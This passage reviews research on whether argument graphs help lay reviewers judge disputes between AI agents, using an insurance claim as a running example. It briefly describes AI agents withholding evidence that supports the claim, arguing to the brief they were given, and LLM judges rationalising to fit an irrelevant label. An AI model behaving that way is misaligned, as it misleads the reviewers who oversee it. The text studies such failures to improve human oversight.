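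A program can enforce only written rules. In another part of the study, a model had to name the type of reasoning behind each argument, but the format didn't list the permitted names. The model entered invalid names in 24 of the 112 graphs, though it never broke the rules on fields with a fixed list. Bąba and Chudziak note that systems such as ArgLLMs compute verdicts without checking the base scores or whether each link should be a support or an attack. A format could require a citation to a document or a track record for each base score, and a program could then reject any score without one. Someone would still have to judge whether the citation justified the score.

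### Two meanings of "faithful"

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reasons for a result. A graph that passes every check is a faithful explanation of the solver's verdict, because the solver used only the graph and its fixed rules.

The same graph may not explain why any agent holds its view. It contains the March report but not the second agent's instructions. That agent may have objected to payment because it was instructed to find grounds for refusal, and the report was the best it could find.

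A graph of agents' stated reasons may not show what led them to their conclusions. Some of the judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested changed their explanations to fit an irrelevant label. In Shu's debates, most of the agreement arose without the models reading one another's reasons, but a reader who saw a graph of the arguments and replies would naturally assume that these had changed the agents' minds. Llama 3's rankings depended partly on the order of the arguments, which the graph's nodes would not show.

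This often doesn't affect whether the claim should be paid. If the March report describes this flat, it counts against the claim whatever led the agent to cite it. The agent's motives matter more for what it left out, since an agent looking for grounds to refuse may never mention evidence that supports the claim. They also matter if the reviewer hopes to change the agent's view, because refuting the March report changes the solver's verdict, but the agent may produce another objection. Showing each agent's instructions beside its arguments would help with both problems.

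### What a lay reviewer could catch

A lay reviewer could find some wrong links from the graph alone by reading each one as a sentence. If the graph shows C supporting B, the sentence is "The March report concerns another flat, which is a reason to think the damage here is older than the policy," which is plainly backwards. The speakers' names can also help, for example when someone appears to attack their own argument. A reviewer can also see that a score has no stated basis, though not what the score should be. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually notice these problems.

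Reviewers can catch other errors only by comparing the graph with the source text. For example, a graph might record an agent's claim as "The March report may concern another flat". This looks plausible, but the original message shows that the agent was certain. Exact quotations can also mislead. A program that checks whether quoted words appear in the source would accept "the March report concerns another flat" even if the agent wrote "I can't confirm that the March report concerns another flat". Reviewers therefore need to see the surrounding sentences and, for a question of fact, the report itself.

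To find an argument that an agent stated but that is missing from the graph, the reviewer has to compare the graph with the full transcript. Software could make this much easier by highlighting every passage that no node cites. The exact check in the layered scheme can't find these omissions, because it only looks at whether each statement in the graph appears in the text.

No comparison will reveal an objection that an agent withheld or that none of them thought of. If damp can come through the shared wall and no agent mentions it, the insurer may pay a claim it should refuse, even if every link and quotation in the graph is accurate. A claims handler with experience of how damp spreads might notice the omission. A lay reviewer's best chance is probably to ask a new agent that hasn't seen the graph what could make the claim invalid, then check whether its answer appears in the graph.

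## Do people evaluate argument graphs as the formal rules do?

In the insurance dispute, the formal rules accept the advice to pay (A) because the reply about the other flat (C) defeats the objection (B). A reviewer who doesn't find that step convincing will distrust the verdict even when the graph is right. Since 2010, researchers have tested how people judge such disputes, mostly with students and short texts that the researchers wrote. No participant saw a graph made by AI agents.

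### Does a defended argument recover?

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2010, with 20 people and six disputes of the same shape as the insurance case. One went roughly like this:

- A: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so Alex didn't get a new battery.

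Participants read A alone and rated its conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Their confidence fell after they read B and rose again after C, but not to its original level. The same happened when two rival replies both attacked B, like C₁ and C₂ in the earlier example about the neighbours' flats. Grounded semantics leaves A undecided in that case while preferred semantics accepts it, so this result favours preferred semantics. Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), caution that such results don't show that the semantics would fit people's judgments in more complex settings.

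Dung's rules have no room for a partial recovery. They accept A before B appears and accept it again once C has answered B. Gradual semantics do allow for it. Petrović and colleagues illustrate this with a formula called the h-categorizer:

strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + sum of its attackers' strengths)

Argument A alone has a strength of 1. B's attack lowers it to 0.5. When C attacks B, B's strength falls to 0.5 and A's partly recovers, to 0.67, much as the participants' confidence did.

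In 2021, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, partly to test whether people reason by something like this formula. Of the 130 people who took part, 103 finished. The average rating of A's conclusion was 5.61 at the start and 5.21 after B and C, so the recovery was incomplete, but by less than half a point.

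Rahwan and colleagues suggested that people suppress their own doubts while reading an experimenter's argument, until the experimenter raises an objection. If that were right, showing all three arguments at once should have prevented the drop. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried this with another 130 people, and average confidence was 5.12, no better than before. A third group first read general versions of all three arguments, for example that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. They were more confident throughout, but their confidence didn't recover fully.

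Even so, the researchers don't think this shows that people prefer arguments with fewer attackers. Participants rated one argument at different moments but never compared an unattacked argument with a different one that had survived an attack. They may also have perceived different attacks from the ones the researchers intended.

The battery dispute shows how that could happen. A says the battery isn't working and B says it is, so it's not clear why B should attack A but not the other way round. Cramer and Guillaume, in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested the 2010 texts on 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts took the supposedly one-way attacks to be one-way. Most took them to run in both directions, which gives a different graph:

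A ⇄ B ⇄ C

This graph has two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B}, and its grounded extension is empty. A is in only one of the preferred extensions, so someone who followed Dung's rules exactly would have good reason to trust A less than before B appeared. We can't tell from the ratings whether people were applying a gradual rule to the intended graph or Dung's rules to this one.

### Twelve graphs about buried treasure

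In a 2019 experiment, Cramer and Guillaume asked 61 undergraduates to imagine an island whose inhabitants say where treasure is buried and call one another untrustworthy. For instance, Greg says that Hans is not to be trusted, and Hans says the same about Irina. Cramer and Guillaume needed attacks whose direction nobody would dispute, and an accusation makes it obvious who is attacking whom. The students also had no outside knowledge of the islanders to draw on.

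The experiment used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in all. Each student received six of them, as text and as a drawing, and marked every argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They then discussed their answers in groups of about three and answered once more alone. The table gives the share of these final answers that each semantics predicted, where guessing would give 33%:

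| Semantics | All 61 students | The 27 students described below |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

The 75% agreement with grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it on 80% of them.

Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers often contradicted one another, for example by accepting both an argument and its attacker. Of the remaining 49, 22 never gave a coherent answer that departed from grounded semantics. They seem to have chosen "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. The other 27 put in more effort, and CF2 semantics predicted their answers best.

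The researchers chose these 27 because they departed from grounded semantics, so CF2's lead over grounded semantics among them is partly circular. Its lead over preferred semantics is better evidence for CF2. CF2 did worse than preferred semantics on only two arguments, both in a graph with a ring of six arguments, where CF2's extra extensions already looked strange in theory.

The students also had guidance that a claims handler opening a graph for the first time would lack. They were told to trust an islander unless they had good reason not to. Worked examples explained that they should accept an argument that nothing attacks and reject one that an accepted argument attacks, which are the first two steps of the grounded procedure. A claims handler might also not want to trust every agent by default.

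In an earlier experiment with smaller graphs, grounded semantics predicted people's answers much worse than the other two. Cramer and Guillaume think the island graphs were harder, so more students fell back on "undecided". If they are right, a reviewer with a 36-argument graph might do the same, even if only one of its arguments is in doubt.

### When people draw the attacks themselves

That earlier experiment was part of a larger one, which *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) reports in full. The 2018 and 2022 papers therefore describe the same people and don't count as separate evidence. The larger experiment involved 130 students, each of whom worked on one dispute. They first drew the attacks between the arguments and then judged which arguments to accept. For each task, they answered alone, discussed it in a group of three to five, and answered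 alone again.

The disputes had three shapes: the chain from the insurance case, two rival replies to the same objection, and three replies that attacked one another in a ring. In one of the disputes with rival replies, A cites a 1972 encyclopedia that calls amylase an enzyme, and B cites a 2006 article that denies it. Two studies from 2011 then correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is a biologically inactive one.

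Working alone, students got 77% to 83% of the possible arrows right, depending on the graph's shape, and 83% to 89% after discussion. These figures include credit for leaving out arrows that don't belong. Of the attacks the researchers intended, students drew only 64% before discussion and 80% afterwards.

Students were especially likely to miss one of the attacks between rival replies. The two replies contradict each other equally, but most students working alone left out the attack from the earlier reply to the later one. Even after discussion, only 55% drew it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest, about their own experiment, that people tend to see attacks as coming from whichever argument they read last, which may also explain this result. In a dispute between AI agents, that tendency would favour the agent that spoke last.

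The judgments depended on the shape:

- *The chain.* After discussion, most students accepted A and C and rejected B, as every semantics predicts. Before discussion, their answers about A were statistically indistinguishable from an even split between the three options.
- *Rival replies.* Most students accepted A, rejected B and left the two replies undecided, both before and after discussion. Preferred and CF2 semantics predict this, and grounded semantics doesn't.
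- *The ring.* Before discussion there was no clear pattern for A or B. Afterwards, 56% of the answers about these two arguments matched CF2 and 12% matched the other two semantics.

The result for the ring rests on 25 students and a single text, and many of the students drew one attack in that text differently from the researchers. The result for the chain seems more important for reviewers. Even with just three arguments, reinstatement became the majority view only after people discussed it in groups. Some may have gone along with their group, as Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer usually works alone, so the first answers are probably the better guide. CF2, the best predictor, correctly predicted only 60% of them, compared with 72% of the final answers.

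The students' own drawings predicted their judgments less well than the researchers' graph did. Applying CF2 semantics to each student's drawing correctly predicted 63.6% of the final answers, while applying it to the researchers' graph predicted 72.4%, even though some students had drawn something else. If students had worked out their verdicts from the arrows they drew, their own drawings should have been the better predictor. Some may have understood the text better than they drew it, and others may have drawn an arrow and then forgotten about it. Either way, someone who corrects a link in a graph won't necessarily see how the correction affects the conclusion, so the software should show the new result at once.

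### Text alone against text with a graph

None of this shows whether a graph helps, because there was no comparison with people who had only the text. Vesic and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 with 98 master's students in special education at the University of Belgrade. Forty-one of them read text alone and 57 also saw a graph. (The results tables print these two numbers the wrong way round, but the percentages in them only work out with 57 people in the graph group.)

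Everyone began with a short tutorial and three control questions, then rated the strength of each argument in 16 disputes from 1 to 4. The table shows how often, on average, their ratings complied with each principle:

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity within one dispute | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between disputes of the same shape | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Independence | 73.1% | 88.8% |
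| Void precedence | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The graph group did better on all 44 individual comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. The largest gain was in anonymity between disputes. Without graphs, it's hard to notice that a dispute about a painter's wives has the same structure as one about a murder.

Not all of this is better reasoning, because the anonymity principle requires people to ignore what the arguments say, which a reviewer shouldn't do. The graph may have made the structure of each dispute easier to see, or it may have distracted people from the content, so that they rated only letters and arrows. The results fit both explanations. Vesic and colleagues expect people with a graph to discuss a question with more insight, but they measured only agreement with the principles.

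Maximality raises a similar problem because it requires the top rating, "very strong", for any argument that nobody attacks, even an irrelevant one. In a dispute about how many sets a tennis match should have, one speaker says that the players' association should give young players more money, and nobody attacks this. Only 21% of the graph group gave the top rating to both of the unattacked arguments in that dispute. It would be hard to call the other 79% wrong, since the argument about money has little to do with the number of sets.

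The graph also didn't help everyone equally. In the graph group, people who resisted the tempting wrong answer to short puzzles complied with the principles more often (a correlation of 0.34), but there was no clear relationship in the text group. A graph may mostly benefit people already inclined to stop and think. Even after the tutorial, only about 75% of participants picked the right one of three graphs for a short text.

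### Three arguments about the weather

Petrović and colleagues left out the tutorial in 2024 and got a very different result. They paid 1,048 adults, mostly from the UK, to rate the arguments in a single dispute from 1 to 5. Some read the dispute about rain and cumulus clouds described earlier. The others read one about drinking water:

- A: It doesn't matter whether you drink natural or lab-produced water.
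- B: Natural things are healthier, so you should drink natural water.
- C: The two are chemically identical, so they affect your health in the same way.

Some people in each group also saw the graph. The researchers counted a set of ratings as complying with reinstatement if C was rated at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. Between 10.3% and 16.5% of people complied, depending on the group. Of the 125 possible sets of three ratings, 20 meet this condition, so random ratings would comply 16% of the time.

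The graph made no detectable difference. These are the average ratings for the rain dispute:

| Group | A: it won't rain | B: there are clouds, so it will | C: they are cumulus clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.30 | 3.16 | 4.14 |
| Text and graph | 2.34 | 3.17 | 4.12 |

People did tend to rate C highest, as void precedence requires. But they put B well above A, although C had just answered B.

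The wording of the question probably explains part of this. Rahwan and colleagues asked how confident people were in A's conclusion, and Guillaume and colleagues asked whether they accepted A. Petrović and colleagues asked how strong each argument was. Someone can believe A's conclusion that it won't rain and still rate A's strength 2 out of 5, because A includes no reason for it.

This makes the result weaker evidence against reinstatement than it appears from the percentages, but it should worry anyone who designs a screen for reviewers. In Dung's theory, accepting A means only that no objection to it remains undefeated. A reviewer who sees "accepted" beside A could easily think the case for A is strong.

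Petrović and colleagues offer another explanation, that people understood C as weakening B but didn't then raise their opinion of A. Their design can't separate these explanations. Each person rated one dispute, people already have views on both topics, and all three arguments appeared at once. A programming error also made the groups very unequal (116, 398, 400 and 133 people), so a small effect of the graph was harder to detect. A large effect seems unlikely, though, because the averages were so close.

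The topic made more difference than the graph did. C averaged about 4.1 in the rain dispute and 3.6 in the water dispute, although it has the same position in both graphs.

### What a tutorial and a pencil can do

The Belgrade participants had a tutorial and the 2024 participants didn't, which might explain why the graph helped only the first group. Teovanović, Vesic and Yun followed this up with a new experiment in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), which partly replicated the Belgrade results. Graphs again improved compliance, but not with the principles they had added, including reinstatement.

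A short tutorial significantly improved compliance with several principles. Working with graphs also helped people who hadn't been given the tutorial, and drawing the graph themselves helped most. Drawing makes people consider how each argument bears on the others, which could help even if they never trace the consequences along the arrows afterwards. The benefit of drawing is therefore compatible with the finding that students' drawings predicted their judgments poorly.

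Reinstatement remained difficult. The researchers suggest that people's intuitive idea of defending an argument differs considerably from the formal one. A few minutes of instruction seem worth giving to any reviewer, but designers shouldn't count on that to make reinstatement obvious.

### Who is wrong when people and rules disagree

Some of the mismatches are plainly people's mistakes. The students who overlooked an attack between two contradictory studies missed something that was in the text. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare this to probability, which people also reason about badly, though nobody takes that as a reason to change the theory. They argue that a theory of argument should be stated in terms that come naturally to people, but needn't copy what people do.

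Researchers have also compared value-based frameworks with ordinary people's intuitions, again cautioning that human reasoning is not a standard of correct reasoning. A mismatch is even harder to interpret with these frameworks, because their predictions depend on how each person ranks the values. Someone who prefers paying now to waiting for a surveyor may care most about prompt help, or may not believe that premiums would rise.

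The rules can also be at fault. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses an objection by the philosopher John Horty, who rejects reinstatement when all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions. Suppose an insurer is estimating the cost of a claim:

- A: Burst pipes usually cost more than €10,000.
- B: In small flats, they usually cost less than €5,000.
- C: In small flats with wooden floors, they usually cost at least €5,000.

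The flat is small and has wooden floors. If the more specific argument wins each time, C defeats B, so B no longer counts against A and the rules reinstate A. The insurer would then expect a bill of more than €10,000, although it has learned from C only that the bill will probably be at least €5,000. People who refuse to reinstate A in this case are therefore right.

This objection doesn't apply to the original insurance dispute, where C takes no position on whether to pay, or to the rain dispute, where C attacks the step from clouds to rain. Horty accepts reinstatement in such cases, so his objection can't explain why people rated A so low.

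The content of the arguments probably explains more of the disagreement than either of these. In the experiment with 130 students, preferred and CF2 semantics predicted 97.5% to 100% of the final answers about A and B when two rival replies concerned scientific publications or the precision of a calculating tool. For news reports, the figure fell to 67.5%. One of the news disputes included the claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion. In the three-argument version, this claim is acceptable under every semantics, but of the 15 students who judged it, six accepted it and six rejected it. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some students found the claim implausible or trusted news reports less than science.

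People also infer attacks from what they already know. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss an example from another experiment, in which one speaker says "We should buy an SUV" and the other replies that they can't afford one. The experimenters drew a single arrow, from the reply to the proposal. A reader could just as well think the two speakers disagree about what to buy, and draw an arrow each way.

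Such knowledge gets in the way when a researcher wants to compare semantics, and the treasure island was meant to exclude it, but a reviewer is there to supply it. The claims handler who won't accept A because damp can come through a shared wall disagrees with the computed verdict because he or she knows something that is missing from the graph.

### Putting a computed verdict on the screen

Participants in these experiments judged the arguments without seeing a solver's conclusion, so the results give only indirect guidance on how to show a verdict. They do suggest that a reviewer shouldn't have to work out the verdict from the arrows. People are least reliable at reinstatement, so the software should put that step into words, for example "The objection about the March report fails because the report concerns another flat." Instead of "accepted", the label beside A could be "no objection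 left standing", which is what the rules establish.

Showing the conflict behind an "undecided" verdict is especially important because people working alone often miss one direction of a two-way attack, and in a large graph they may mark every argument as doubtful.

These experiments are a poor reason to choose one semantics over another. CF2 predicted people's answers best overall, but its lead was often small, and the evidence on rings comes from few people. A cautious insurer can still use grounded semantics, as long as it explains to reviewers why a case that looks settled to them is labelled undecided.

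It would also help to ask reviewers for their own view before showing them the verdict. If the two differ, the software shouldn't treat either the reviewer or the graph as mistaken. It could prompt the reviewer to identify the step they reject. Someone who had overlooked C could then read it and reconsider, while the claims handler would point to the arrow from C to B and explain about the wall.

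## Do graphs help lay reviewers catch AI mistakes?

A reviewer without a graph will usually read the agents' own words, so a graph is worth building only if it helps reviewers more than that text does. Text leaves much room for improvement, since people who read two AIs arguing opposite sides of a question judge it more accurately than they did beforehand but still get about four in ten wrong.

### Judging a debate from the transcript

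Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 92 people to choose between two statements about science or technology. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Participants first chose unaided, then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of about 100 words.

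Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of participants switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Two other groups read debates from the same set before a discussion. Across all three groups, which totaled 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The debates clearly helped, but 59% is still closer to guessing than to reliable review.

A single adviser didn't help. Another 80 people questioned one copy of the model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than after a debate. This is a reason to worry about giving reviewers one well-written case instead of the dispute.

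Combining readers' votes helped a little. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion didn't help. Among 127 people who discussed a debate in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The students in the previous section, however, got better at reinstatement after discussion. The difference may be that a group can spot a logical step that one member missed but can't supply a fact that none of them knows.

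Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Earlier experiments with human judges also had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in 2022, but in 2023 debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debates raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%.

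In the supersonic debate, the debater on the false side argued that no supersonic airliner worked reliably at the time, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false, because Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A graph could give that premise its own node and show that the whole case depends on it. A reader who had never heard of Concorde would still have to look up whether it was true, which the researchers had told participants not to do.

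### Four models' reasoning in three formats

Only one of these studies compares a graph with a transcript of several models' reasoning. In the method that Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, propose, four small open models each attempt a question three times without seeing one another's work. A larger model breaks each of the 12 attempts into steps and notes which earlier steps each one rests on. The program then merges steps that make the same claim and gives each merged step a weight:

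weight = (share of attempts that state the step) × (average weight of its strongest set of premises)

A starting fact has no premises, so its weight is the share of attempts that state it. If 8 of 12 attempts state a step and its best premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. The program picks the answer with the highest weight and traces the best-supported path from it back to the starting facts. It can also trace the best-supported path for a rival answer.

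The reader therefore sees one path to the majority answer and another to the minority answer, with no attacks between them. Suppose eight of 12 attempts at the insurance claim ended with the answer "pay" and four with "refuse". One path might run from the photos, through "the March report concerns another flat", to payment. The other would run from the March report, through "the damage is older than the policy", to refusal. The reader can see that the paths differ over the report, but no arrow shows that the first is a reply to the second.

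Eighteen graduate students tested the format on six questions each, for a total of 108 trials. The questions involved US tax cases, medical exam cases and short stories such as murder mysteries, and the majority answer was wrong for half of the questions. Each student saw two questions as a debate transcript, two as the 12 attempts with a vote count, and two as the graph. They then answered two multiple-choice questions about which main point most attempts relied on and where the dissenting attempts differed from the rest.

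| | Graph | 12 attempts with vote count | Debate transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per question | 3.4 min | 5.1 min | 4.4 min |
| Median effort (1–5) | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

The graph took significantly less effort than the vote format. It also looked faster, but the difference was just short of statistically significant, and an appendix gives the graph's median time as 2.9 minutes rather than the 3.4 reported elsewhere. Fourteen of the 18 students ranked the graph easiest, and 14 said they would choose it in future.

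The researchers never asked the students whether the majority answer was right. Half of the majority answers were wrong, so that question would have tested whether students could catch mistakes. The study tested only reading, and the students read no more accurately with the graph, even though the graph showed beside each step how many of the 12 attempts had stated it.

The time saved may also have little to do with the diagram. The graph format showed two short paths of labelled steps with a small diagram beside them and left out the original attempts, so a plain list of the same steps might have been just as quick.

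The students also checked how well the program had built the graphs. In 90 judgments of extracted steps, they rated 64% fully grounded in the source text, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported. Parulekar and colleagues reasonably conclude that the program rarely invents anything. The partly grounded steps are the main concern for a reviewer, though, because they could include distorted paraphrases.

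In another 270 judgments of paired steps, the students agreed with 98% of the program's decisions to keep two steps separate but only 83% of its decisions to merge them. A wrong merge inflates the count beside a step. Even a correct count can mislead, because models can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges did. In one medical case, six attempts gave the same wrong name for a birth defect, so the error looked well supported.

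The graph format works best when a dispute comes down to one step. One tax question was whether Alice counted as Bob's relative under a rule covering the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight attempts answered no and four answered yes. Yes was correct, because Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother. The other eight attempts had treated Alice as the taxpayer instead of Bob. The graph shows the step where the two sides disagree, which a vote count would not, so anyone with the rule in front of them can settle the dispute.

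### Finding a planted error in a solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*) asked 125 undergraduates to find mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others used one of three interactive versions: the same text shown one step at a time, lines of simplified code, or a graph with quantities as nodes and calculations as links.

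With the graph, students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, against 73.5% with plain text. That sounds impressive until one notices that a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Pointing to the faulty step is a better test:

| Format | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.2% |

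Most of the gain over plain text therefore appears without any graph. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how often students judged a solution correctly. All three placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the given numbers and kept each quantity in the same colour throughout. The plain text did none of this. A developer with little time could add those features before a graph.

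A maths solution also has no opposing side. The best evidence on graphs that include objections comes from another experiment, which compared its graph with a better text.

### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns one model's reasoning into an argument graph. Premises lead to intermediate conclusions and then to a final one, and each link marks either support or an objection. GPT-5.4 first writes the argument as a structured map, and the program derives both a graph and a text from it, so the two have the same content. The text has headings and bullet points, much like an ordinary chatbot answer, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a graph and unbroken prose.

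The results come from 204 online participants, each of whom saw either graphs or text, for either verbal or visual puzzles. In one type of verbal puzzle, participants worked out when somebody could have gone to the park, given what that person did at other hours. In the visual puzzles, the task was to find the shape that completes a grid of patterns.

Everyone did 15 puzzles. They answered each one, read the model's reasoning, and answered again. In five of the 15, the model had argued for a wrong answer. The researchers measured four things:

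- *Over-trust* is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.
- *Error correction* is how often they rejected its wrong answer and also found the right one.
- *Under-trust* is how often they rejected the AI when it was right.
- *Appropriate trust* is the share of all trials in which they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

The table gives the change when people saw a graph instead of text, in percentage points:

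| Measure | Verbal, all | Verbal, hard only | Visual, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | no significant change |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust | no significant change | no significant change | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | no significant change | +5.7 (borderline) | −16.5 |

Presenting the argument as a graph cut over-trust by 20 points on hard verbal puzzles, a large effect for a change of layout. This result is the best direct evidence so far that an argument graph can help lay people catch an AI's mistakes.

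The result rests on very few puzzles, since only four hard ones and one easy one came with wrong reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the graph helped on hard verbal puzzles but not on easy ones. For over-trust and error correction, the finding about easy puzzles depends on a single puzzle. Their analysis allowed for differences between people but not between puzzles, so the benefit may carry over to new puzzles less reliably than the significance tests suggest.

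Appropriate trust rose by only 5.7 points, much less than the 20-point fall in over-trust. Four of the ten hard puzzles had wrong reasoning, so the fall in over-trust should have added about 8 points to appropriate trust. The increase was smaller probably because people with graphs also rejected correct reasoning more often, by around 4 points. The graph probably made them somewhat more suspicious in general as well as better at spotting errors.

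### Why graphs hurt on visual puzzles

On visual puzzles, both easy and hard, people with graphs rejected more correct reasoning and corrected fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. A verbal puzzle is a chain of inferences, so a graph can show each inference as a node and each dependence between two inferences as a link. The reader can check the inferences in order until one fails.

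The graph described a visual pattern puzzle in statements about shapes, so readers had to keep the picture in mind while they worked through the statements. Participants asked for visual aids, such as highlights drawn on the puzzle itself, including over a quarter of those who had read the text version.

The researchers add that the graph may have made people feel they understood the reasoning, so they didn't check it. One sign of this is that people spent less time on each visual puzzle with a graph than with text (28 seconds against 37). But false confidence in the AI can't fully explain the results, because it would have made people accept more of the correct reasoning, and they accepted much less. Hurried or muddled reading would explain both kinds of mistake. The experiment didn't include a version with marks on the picture, so the proposed mechanism is plausible but untested.

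The insurance claim also includes photos. With a node that reads "photos show a burst pipe", the reviewer has to rely on a description of the picture. If the photo actually shows a loose joint, the reviewer can't discover that by studying the links. The node should open the photo itself, with the supposed burst marked.

### People liked the format that served them worse

On verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, people found them more demanding than text and rated them about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for satisfaction, ease of use and how much they had learned. On visual puzzles, where graphs did harm, people rated them about 0.7 to 1 point higher than text for being satisfying, engaging and helpful. Each participant used only one format, so nobody compared the two directly, but a company that chose the format with the higher customer ratings would have picked the less effective one for both kinds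 of puzzle.

In *Reasoning Consensus*, 14 of 18 students preferred having the graph. They may have been right that it saved them effort, but we can't infer much from their preference about whether they would have caught a wrong answer.

Some of the dislike of the graph on verbal puzzles seems to have come from the graph helping people see the AI's mistakes. A reviewer's growing distrust of an unreliable AI can easily look like dissatisfaction with the interface. Nearly a quarter of the verbal-puzzle group linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was correct, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One person wrote that after seeing an error they no longer trusted the AI to be right.

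The graph's effects also varied with how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call *need for cognition* and that the study measured with four questions beforehand. The graph reduced over-trust more among people who scored higher, but it also increased their under-trust more. When Wang and colleagues split the verbal group in half by score, graphs cut over-trust by 19.5 points in the higher-scoring half and made no reliable difference in the other. The higher scorers were also the ones who rated the graph worse than text.

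The split is exploratory, but it fits the earlier result from Belgrade, where people who resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles benefited more from graphs. A graph probably just makes checking easier for people who were already willing to do it, so a claims handler with two minutes per file might gain very little.

### What to put on the screen

Before building the final version, Wang and colleagues showed a rough one to ten people from their own institution and asked them to sketch something better. Participants said that nodes with full sentences felt like rereading the text, that the lines were hard to tell apart, and that large graphs needed a lot of dragging. They wanted to rule out the bad options first and then compare the rest. One suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each.

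The final version followed most of this advice:

- Each node holds a few words, and the full statement appears when the reader points at it.
- Supports and objections differ in both colour and line style.
- The program limits the number of nodes.
- Readers can open and close branches.

People who used it rated these features between 5.4 and 5.7 out of 7 for helpfulness, with the expandable branches rated highest. Ratings are poor evidence here because they predicted performance so badly. The experiment also had no group working with a feature removed, so it can't show which features helped people catch errors. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study also liked consistent colours. Seeing one step at a time suited the graph much better than the code, with 97% of graph users rating it neutral or positive, compared with 57% of code users.

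Short node text can leave out qualifications that reviewers need, and the ratings wouldn't reveal this. The tool usually reduces a statement to two things and a relation between them, such as "March report – concerns – another flat". If the original statement is "The March report may concern another flat", the word most likely to be lost is "may", which the reviewer needs. A program that shortens statements should keep words such as "may", "not" and "only".

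Limiting a graph to three or four layers of three to five nodes allows only nine to 20 nodes, too few for the 36-argument graphs that MArgE can produce. Closing branches saves space but can hide the argument that decides the case, as the cluster of objections about old damp hid the March report. A solver could help by removing each argument in turn and recomputing the verdict. The screen could then keep open every branch containing an argument whose removal changes the verdict. In the insurance graph, removing argument C turns a payment into a refusal, so C should be visible from the start.

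Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also gave their own answer before seeing any reasoning, and the screen didn't display a recommended answer separately. The gains on verbal puzzles were therefore in addition to any benefit from these two precautions, which many real systems lack. A designer who copies the graph should probably copy the precautions too.

### From one model's reasoning to a dispute between agents

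The finding about mistakes in verbal reasoning is the most likely to carry over. If an agent misapplies a clause of the policy and the clause is on the screen, a reviewer is in much the same position as someone checking a verbal puzzle, so laying out the steps as nodes and links would probably help. The warnings about pictures and about trusting user ratings probably carry over too, since neither depends on how many models produced the reasoning.

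A graph may help readers of a dispute transcript more or less than it helped readers in that experiment, but neither possibility has been tested. It may help less because the experiment's text readers saw only one model's case, with whatever objections that model included, while a transcript already contains an opponent looking for mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that having such an opponent is enough to correct many more beliefs than it damages. A graph may help more because real transcripts are long and badly organised compared with a bulleted summary.

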